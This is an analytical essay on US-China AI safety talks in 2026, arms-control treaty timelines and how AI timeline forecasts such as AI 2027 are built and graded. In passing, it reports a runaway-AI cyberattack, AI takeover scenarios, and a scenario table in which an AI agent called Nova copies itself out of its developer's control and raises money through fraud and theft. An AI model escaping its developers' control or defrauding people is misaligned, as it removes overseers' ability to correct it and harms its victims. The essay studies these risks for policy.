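The Hugging Face attack did not persuade the American government to limit AI development. Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers and said that AI companies were free to slow down whenever they liked, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. If governments treat accidents as the fault of one company, they will respond with rules on liability or security and will have less reason to seek mutual restraint with a rival.

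An incident could also increase the rivalry. A country under cyberattack from a runaway AI might think the other government had ordered it. A warning channel makes this mistake less likely, provided the company responsible has noticed the problem and told its own government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche warns that the US and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond.

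Whether AI incidents lead to agreement or rivalry depends more on the kind of incident than on the number. An accident that harms the responsible company's own country is evidence that the technology is dangerous to everyone, but an attack by criminals using a Chinese model looks to American officials like a reason to stay ahead of China.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired a first round of talks on AI between officials in September. The September summit produced a plan for regular talks and the incident channel. Neither side's account includes any limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

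*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the White House's description, and EconoTimes compares that description with the Chinese foreign ministry's.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Agenda set in September | risks and benefits; Bessent later added testing before release and human authority over important decisions | risks and benefits |
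| Military use, November | humans take part in all military decisions, and AI may not take major military action by itself | AI must always remain under human control |

The different names matter little, though the White House claimed both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". The last row shows a larger difference. The American version comes from a television interview with Bessent the day after the summit, and VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's summary mentions no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control.

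The new understanding would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a strict version would have almost no effect on when advanced AI arrives, because it would restrict how armies use AI but not AI research.

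A second round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as upcoming, and it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

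Chinese commentators proposed a slightly different agenda. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, calls for the two sides to define what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. It also calls for them to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to do so, and for more countries to have a say. Gilad Abiri's essay in Caixin proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

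These measures would improve safety more than they would slow AI. Tests before release would mostly slow adoption. Definitions and reporting rules would add no delay, but a pacing agreement would need both. For example, governments cannot cap dangerous capabilities until they agree on which ones are dangerous.

### Politics at home

Trump has rejected slowing down, saying in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He is less hostile to safety rules, and told Fox News after meeting Xi that both leaders wanted regulations. The two positions are compatible if the rules he has in mind cost American companies little.

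Some American politicians want much more. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people controlling AI a thousand times smarter than they are. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, but a new Congress cannot negotiate with China on the president's behalf. Unless Trump changes his mind, an agreement to slow AI will probably have to wait for his successor, who takes office in January 2029. A deal that year would match the date in *AI 2040*.

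The debate has changed because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a slower pace, while governments usually expect an industry to resist limits. Their request makes it easier for a future US president to act. In China it can have the opposite effect, because it looks like an attempt by the leading companies to protect their lead. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests.

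Divisions within the American government make its promises less reliable. Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for leaving a company suspected of chip smuggling off a trade blacklist. The dispute grew out of a scandal in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lost his job over his relationship with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry calls the spying allegations groundless. Even if they are, a president who offered China more chips in the following months would have been accused of being soft on espionage.

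China has no comparable public argument over whether to pause. That could make it easier for Xi to commit to an agreement, but also to abandon one, since no opposition party or free press would expose a covert project.

### How far relations could stretch

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow. A good deal of evidence supports him. The two governments left the hardest subject, the pace of development, out of their talks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November either, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

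The wider relationship is hard to judge. Three meetings between the two leaders in one year, with a fourth planned for December in Miami, are a sign of unusually close contact. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. But much of this depends on the leaders' personal rapport. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in American politics as threats to the détente. A crisis over Taiwan would be a greater threat than any of these.

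The optimists base their case on both countries' vulnerability. If AI that escapes control would harm both countries wherever it was built, each has an interest in what the other's developers do. Each could probably also sabotage the other's largest projects, so neither can count on finishing a race undisturbed. On this view, a deal becomes realistic when both governments understand how vulnerable they are, even if they still distrust each other. 玉渊谭天 found people involved in the contacts more hopeful than a few months earlier and wrote that both sides were willing to cooperate. Sisson thinks later agreements could build on even a modest one.

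Cold War history supports the optimists' view that bad relations do not make agreement impossible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their arms control treaties as enemies. But by then both governments had accepted that neither could win a nuclear war, while American leaders still talk about AI as a race that someone can win. McGuire's judgement therefore seems right for the next year or two, but it could quickly become wrong if an accident or new evidence changed the belief that the race can be won.

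The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 5–20% chance of something like Plan A looks reasonable in this light. The 2026 talks were not heading towards limits, so most of that chance depends on the US and Chinese governments changing their minds.

### How long a treaty takes

Even willing governments need time to negotiate. The table shows how long six arms control agreements took from the start of formal talks until they came into force. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The last column shows when an AI agreement would come into force if it took as long as each of these, counting from the talks of September 2026.

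| Agreement | Talks began | In force | Years | Same time from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | May 2009 | February 2011 | 1.7 | mid-2028 |
| Iran nuclear deal | October 2013 | January 2016 | 2.3 | end of 2028 |
| ABM Treaty | November 1969 | October 1972 | 2.9 | mid-2029 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 4.9 | autumn 2031 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | June 1988 | 6.5 | early 2033 |
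| START | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12.4 | early 2039 |

At the median pace of about four years, an agreement would come in the second half of 2030. Even at the pace of the fastest of the six negotiations, it would not come before the end of 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to exist. The deal in *AI 2040* would have to be negotiated about as fast as the ABM Treaty was. If the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute are right about 2050, governments could take as long as they did over START and still have a decade left.

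These dates are probably too early for a process like the current one. The September talks were not negotiations about limits, so the negotiating period has not really started. New START was quick because its negotiators could adapt the inspection rules of the treaty it replaced, and nobody has written such rules for AI. The table also leaves out failures, such as the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the American Senate never approved, and the comprehensive nuclear test ban signed in 1996, which has still not come into force.

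On the other hand, much of the time in the table was spent in deadlock. The INF talks stopped for more than a year after the Soviet delegation walked out. START took over three years to enter into force after it was signed, largely because the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime. Before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the two sides argued for years about how many inspections would be needed to detect underground tests. Once they left those tests out, the final talks took less than two weeks.

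Negotiators could reach an AI agreement sooner by starting with limits they can already verify, such as a complete halt to training. Governments in a hurry might agree on a temporary halt first and work out a more permissive system later. An American president could sign such an agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. It could take effect within months, as the direct line between Washington and Moscow did in 1963, but the next president could withdraw just as easily.

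## How the dates are produced and how they have held up

How long governments have to negotiate depends on when advanced AI would arrive without an agreement, and forecasters often revise that date. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project reported in April. That revision of about 18 months is several times the delay estimated earlier for a one-year blockade of Taiwan.

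The dates also come from three different methods, and only one of them gives a reader any idea how likely a date is.

| Method | Examples | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A single detailed story | *AI 2027* | none for the story as a whole |
| A set of scenarios built from combinations of uncertainties | Centre for Future Generations, British government | none, by choice |
| A forecast with probabilities | AI Futures Project's updates, Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the forecasting site Metaculus | yes |

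### A single detailed story

Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* was written because, although many people said that AI might take over, hardly anyone had worked out step by step how it would happen. A concrete story gives critics something definite to disagree with and helps people who find it convincing decide what to work on. It also reaches readers who would never finish an abstract argument.

The writers tried to be as plausible as they could at that level of detail, but every added detail makes the whole story less likely, because all the parts have to come true. If a story makes ten claims, and each has an 80% chance of coming true if the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such claims it is about 1%. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops in *AI 2027* a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, so the full story cannot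 be more likely than that, however accurate its dates are.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not make the story realistic either. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would leave it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. The writers tried to avoid making the future too normal, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises.

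The year in the title is 2027 partly because the story took a long time to write. Between Lifland's first draft in early 2024 and publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved later than 2027. Shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come well before the median if many later years each have a slightly smaller chance.

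The writers added the second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They spent some time trying to write a version in which people slowed AI down long enough to be confident it was safe, but they could not find a politically realistic way for that to happen.

### Scenarios from combinations of uncertainties

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. To build them, the think tank listed 25 factors that could change the course of AI and kept nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States and China have both launched huge projects to outpace each other. Each factor is either true or false, which allows 512 combinations. The researchers discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or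 irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised these with help from 20 outside experts.

Probabilities were considered for the five scenarios but left out so that policymakers would take each one seriously. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scenarios to show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems. Two of the five directly concern cooperation and conflict.

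| Year | Diplomacy | Arms Race |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Researchers from the United States, Europe and China work together more on AI safety | Washington starts a secret project with three AI companies, and China merges its companies' efforts |
| 2027 | An AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and raises about $140,000, mainly through fraud and theft | China steals American models and has caught up by June |
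| 2028 | Governments hold an emergency summit and pay for safety research | The United States refuses a pause in July because nobody can verify it; in August, China invades or blockades Taiwan |
| 2029 | The United States and China ban the public release of more capable models | If war is avoided, a fragile truce holds, with auditors in data centres and heavy limits on commercial AI |
| 2031 | A treaty licenses developers up to a capability limit, or the ban begins to give way to competition | – |
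| 2032 | With the treaty, world output grows by 7% a year | – |

The Arms Race scenario starts faster and then stalls. In early 2028 of the story, the United States is projected to have superhuman AI before 2029, but within months the two countries are at war or in a nuclear standoff. Taiwan's leading chip factories burn if there is a war, while the truce in the standoff keeps most of AI's economic potential from being realized.

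The 2029 deal in Diplomacy restricts the release of new models but leaves companies free to develop them, so it lengthens adoption time and has little effect on capability time. In the ending without a treaty, the leading company has AI by mid-2031 with the research intuition of a specialised scientist in most fields. The company could run tens of thousands of copies at about fifty times human speed, but the deal keeps them out of the economy. Even in the ending with a treaty, growth is only 7% in 2032, compared with about 50% for American output in *AI 2040*.

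The centre's assumptions about computing differ little between the two scenarios. In both, the largest training run grows 3.25-fold a year at first. This growth then slows by a factor of 0.85 a year in Diplomacy and 0.875 in Arms Race. If the factor applies to each year's growth multiple, the largest run after five years is about a third bigger in Arms Race, and Arms Race would have reached Diplomacy's five-year level about five months earlier. The Nova incident then slows computing growth in one scenario, and the invasion slows it in the other. The researchers chose all of these inputs to fit the stories, so the numbers are not evidence of how rivalry affects the pace of AI development.

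The researchers discarded the combination of an arms race without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority unless it was improving very fast. Every arms race in the set therefore takes place in a world where AI would advance quickly even without the race. This makes comparisons across the whole set misleading, because anyone who compared Arms Race with the slower scenarios would attribute the extra speed to rivalry when it came from the technology.

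The centre's work also depends partly on the AI Futures Project's. The centre consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, among other experts, and used the computing projections from *AI 2027* as an upper bound, so similar dates from the two groups are only weak confirmation of each other.

### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the 2023 set, officials defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. Checks for consistency reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 version has a sixth uncertainty and one new scenario. It does not assess how likely each scenario is, and it assumes that the British government does not intervene.

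The scores run from 1 to 5 and describe the world in 2030. A 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | high | hurried by the race | widespread | low |

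The scenarios include poor cooperation alongside slow, moderate and very fast AI progress. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips, and AI progress slows after 2028. In Take-Off, an arms race accompanies AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but opposite scores for cooperation.

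Adoption goes further in Transformation Economy, where countries cooperate least, but the Government Office for Science attributes this mainly to commercial pressure. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing keep people involved in most tasks. The economy in that scenario could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or at most 2.9% a year. This growth is close to what the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected, and the economy remains far from highly automated.

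### Forecasts with probabilities

The AI Futures Project calculates its dates and then adjusts them by judgement. Until recently its calculation relied on METR's time horizon. In August 2026 the project added the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers write software with AI than without it. The project gives coding uplift the most weight.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals:

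> months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

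| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's estimates) | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |

The uplift of 4 is the geometric mean from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The figures 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of the range in a METR study. METR believes its range is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The largest disagreement in the table is therefore about present uplift, and better measurement could reduce it.

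The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own numbers for it.

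Finally, the forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and for a possible shortage of training data.

### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

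A survey could ask forecasters when advanced AI will arrive if the United States and China reach an agreement, and when it will arrive if they don't. The difference between the two answers may not equal the delay that the agreement causes, because worlds in which governments reach an agreement may also differ from other worlds in other ways.

The following example is invented. Without an agreement between governments, advanced AI would arrive in either 2030 or 2045, with equal odds. Governments have a 10% chance of reaching an agreement if the date is 2030 and a 30% chance if it is 2045, because they then have longer to negotiate. An agreement delays arrival by eight years in either case.

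The overall chance of an agreement is

> 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

Of that 20%, 5 points come from the early default and 15 from the late one. If there is an agreement, the default was therefore 2030 with a probability of 25% and 2045 with a probability of 75%. Adding the eight years gives a mean arrival of

> 0.25 × 2038 + 0.75 × 2053 ≈ 2049

The remaining 80% divides into 45 points for the early default and 35 for the late one, or 56% and 44%. Without an agreement, the mean arrival is

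> 0.5625 × 2030 + 0.4375 × 2045 ≈ 2037

The agreement causes only eight years of the 12.7-year gap. The other 4.7 years arise because agreements are more common in worlds where AI would have come late anyway.

The error can also go in the other direction, because governments might be more likely to agree if AI were advancing fast enough to frighten them.

| Chance of agreement if the default is 2030 | If the default is 2045 | Mean arrival with an agreement | Mean arrival without | Gap in years |
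|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2049.3 | 2036.6 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 2045.5 | 2037.5 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 10% | 2041.8 | 2038.4 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 5% | 2039.2 | 2040.6 | −1.4 |

In the last row, AI arrives earlier on average in worlds with an agreement than in worlds without one, even though every agreement delays it by eight years. The difference between the two averages equals the true effect of an agreement only if the chance of an agreement does not depend on when AI would arrive without one.

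To estimate the effect, a forecaster has to keep the default fixed and change only the policy. *AI 2040* comes close, because its race branch and its main story share a history until the deal. The histories in Diplomacy and Arms Race already differ in 2025, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the policy. The AI Futures Project has changed its model to simulate the training of the leading company's best AI. A user can now reduce the computing available for AI development, keep everything else fixed and see how far the date moves.

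### How *AI 2027* has held up

Kokotajlo and colleagues made dated predictions in *AI 2027* that readers can check. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland graded the predictions for 2025. They divided actual progress by predicted progress and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
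| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score was 72% when the story began, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and growth in computing was mostly on schedule, although no company seemed to have done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

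The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. The median of the individual predictions is 84%, but 7 of the 15 concern computing, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative than predictions about what AI can do. In the story, superintelligence arrives about 32 months after publication. It would arrive in mid-2029 at 65% of that pace and in mid-2028 at 84%.

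In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the worst misses, the coding score. The project's biggest error in the new round was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it used, though the writers wonder whether they picked the wrong survey.

The speed-up in AI research is the most important of these measures and the hardest to grade. In an exchange with the blog Second Thoughts, one of the writers called the figure an educated guess, because nobody can observe it directly. Much of the apparent shortfall comes from a revised starting point. The story came out before METR published its trial of early-2025 tools, in which programmers took longer with AI than without it. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate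 for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

Other detailed stories have a similarly mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) could almost pass for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade, and its failure weakens the essay's argument about rivalry between states. These stories are among the best known of their kind, and people tend to forget the ones that failed early.

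None of this yet tests the most distinctive claim in *AI 2027*, that AI research speeds up enormously once AI can do the coding. The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 could be right even if all its later ones are wrong.

### Criticism of the timeline model

The best-known criticism of the model behind *AI 2027* came from a physicist who writes under the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, for example, then all the later ones together take a limited time:

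> 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Starting from 15 minutes, it reaches a working month of 167 hours after about 28 months. Starting from one second, which is 900 times shorter, it reaches that level only 11 months later. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting value would cause a delay of 44 months. titotal argued that neither the data nor the theory justified such a curve, and that assuming it largely determined the answer. He also found that a graph the writers had shared did not match their model.

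Lifland accepted several of the criticisms in his reply, including the one about the graph, and revised the model. He still defended an accelerating trend, arguing that going from one-day to two-day tasks may require more new skills than going from one-year to two-year tasks, and that an AI that could handle work of any length would have no finite time horizon. His own forecast had also never followed the model closely. The model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his median was 2030, which he now thinks was more accurate.

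The error in the graph also affects how accurate the forecast appears. By early 2026, measured time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory, or about on schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one in the graph, or about a third slower.

titotal seems to have been right about the main weakness. The AI Futures Project itself now lists "huge weaknesses" in forecasts from time horizons. It is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, and people who disagree about acceleration get vastly different dates from the same data. That is why it looked for other measures. Coding uplift avoids much of this problem, but it is harder to measure.

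### Revisions and misses in both directions

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. It cited a new version of METR's measurements as one reason for the shift in April. Many people had misread the earlier changes, so in January it published a correction of common misunderstandings. One source of confusion is that the milestone changed from a loosely defined AGI to the Automated Coder.

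Forecasts on Metaculus have also moved both earlier and later. In 2020 its users thought AGI was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, they gave even odds of AGI by 2031. In July 2026, after a period of rapid progress, the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, more than a year later than the 2024 forecast.

Expert panels have more often predicted that AI would reach benchmarks later than it did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect its 2050 date for AGI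 to move earlier, though benchmarks measure only part of what that definition of AGI requires.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025, which included both overestimates and underestimates. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, compared with the actual 81%, but predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue.

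One wrong input can ruin an otherwise careful forecast. In a comment on the grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo, a reader quotes Scott Alexander's explanation of why Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI went wrong. Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, based mostly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, when the figure for frontier AI was about 200%. A 1,000-fold improvement takes 26 years at 30% a year and a little over six at 200%.

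### What nobody has tested

Nearly all of this record concerns what AI can do and how much money it earns. The main prediction about rivalry whose date has passed was that China would make an all-out effort by mid-2026, and it appears to have been wrong. The forecast that Chinese models would be about six months behind American ones was close, but it is mostly a forecast about technology.

No forecast of the cooperative pathway has been tested yet. The deals in *AI 2040* and Diplomacy are both set in 2029, and nobody has observed how much a pacing agreement slows AI. A good record of predicting benchmark results would not show that a forecaster understands treaties, inspections or how quickly algorithms leak.

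Events in 2026 allow a small comparison with Diplomacy, a scenario in which an AI breaks out of its developer's control in late 2027 and the two presidents then set up a hotline. The Hugging Face attack and the American-Chinese incident channel came more than a year earlier. In the scenario, AI safety rises to the top of diplomatic agendas within weeks of the incident, whereas the American government still opposed limits after the real attack. The centre never presented its story as a prediction, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that an incident of this size is enough to change governments' priorities.

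### What to ask about a date

To interpret a date for advanced AI, a reader needs to know which milestone it refers to, what would happen by default, how a policy changes the date, and which assumption affects it most. The table answers these questions for three of the dates above. The last row is a judgement.

| | Superintelligence in 2040 (*AI 2040*) | AGI by 2050 (experts' median) | World growth of 7% in 2032 (Diplomacy) |
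|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | affordable AI on commercial sale that outperforms most professionals | faster growth, with people still in many jobs |
| Default | 2030 without a deal | none given, and panellists could allow for regulation or war | none given |
| Mechanism | a shared limit on capability and a halt at expert level | none | licences for developers, after a frightening incident |
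| Assumption that moves it most | how far regulators can slow algorithms | how strictly the panel reads the definition | that one incident changes both governments' minds |

Of the three dates, only the one in *AI 2040* comes with a default, so it is the only one from which readers can calculate a delay. That delay depends on the milestone, and the same deal delays expert-level AI by only four or five years. If the default changes, readers have to recalculate the delay. They could move both dates three years earlier and keep the same delay only if governments could also sign the deal three years sooner.
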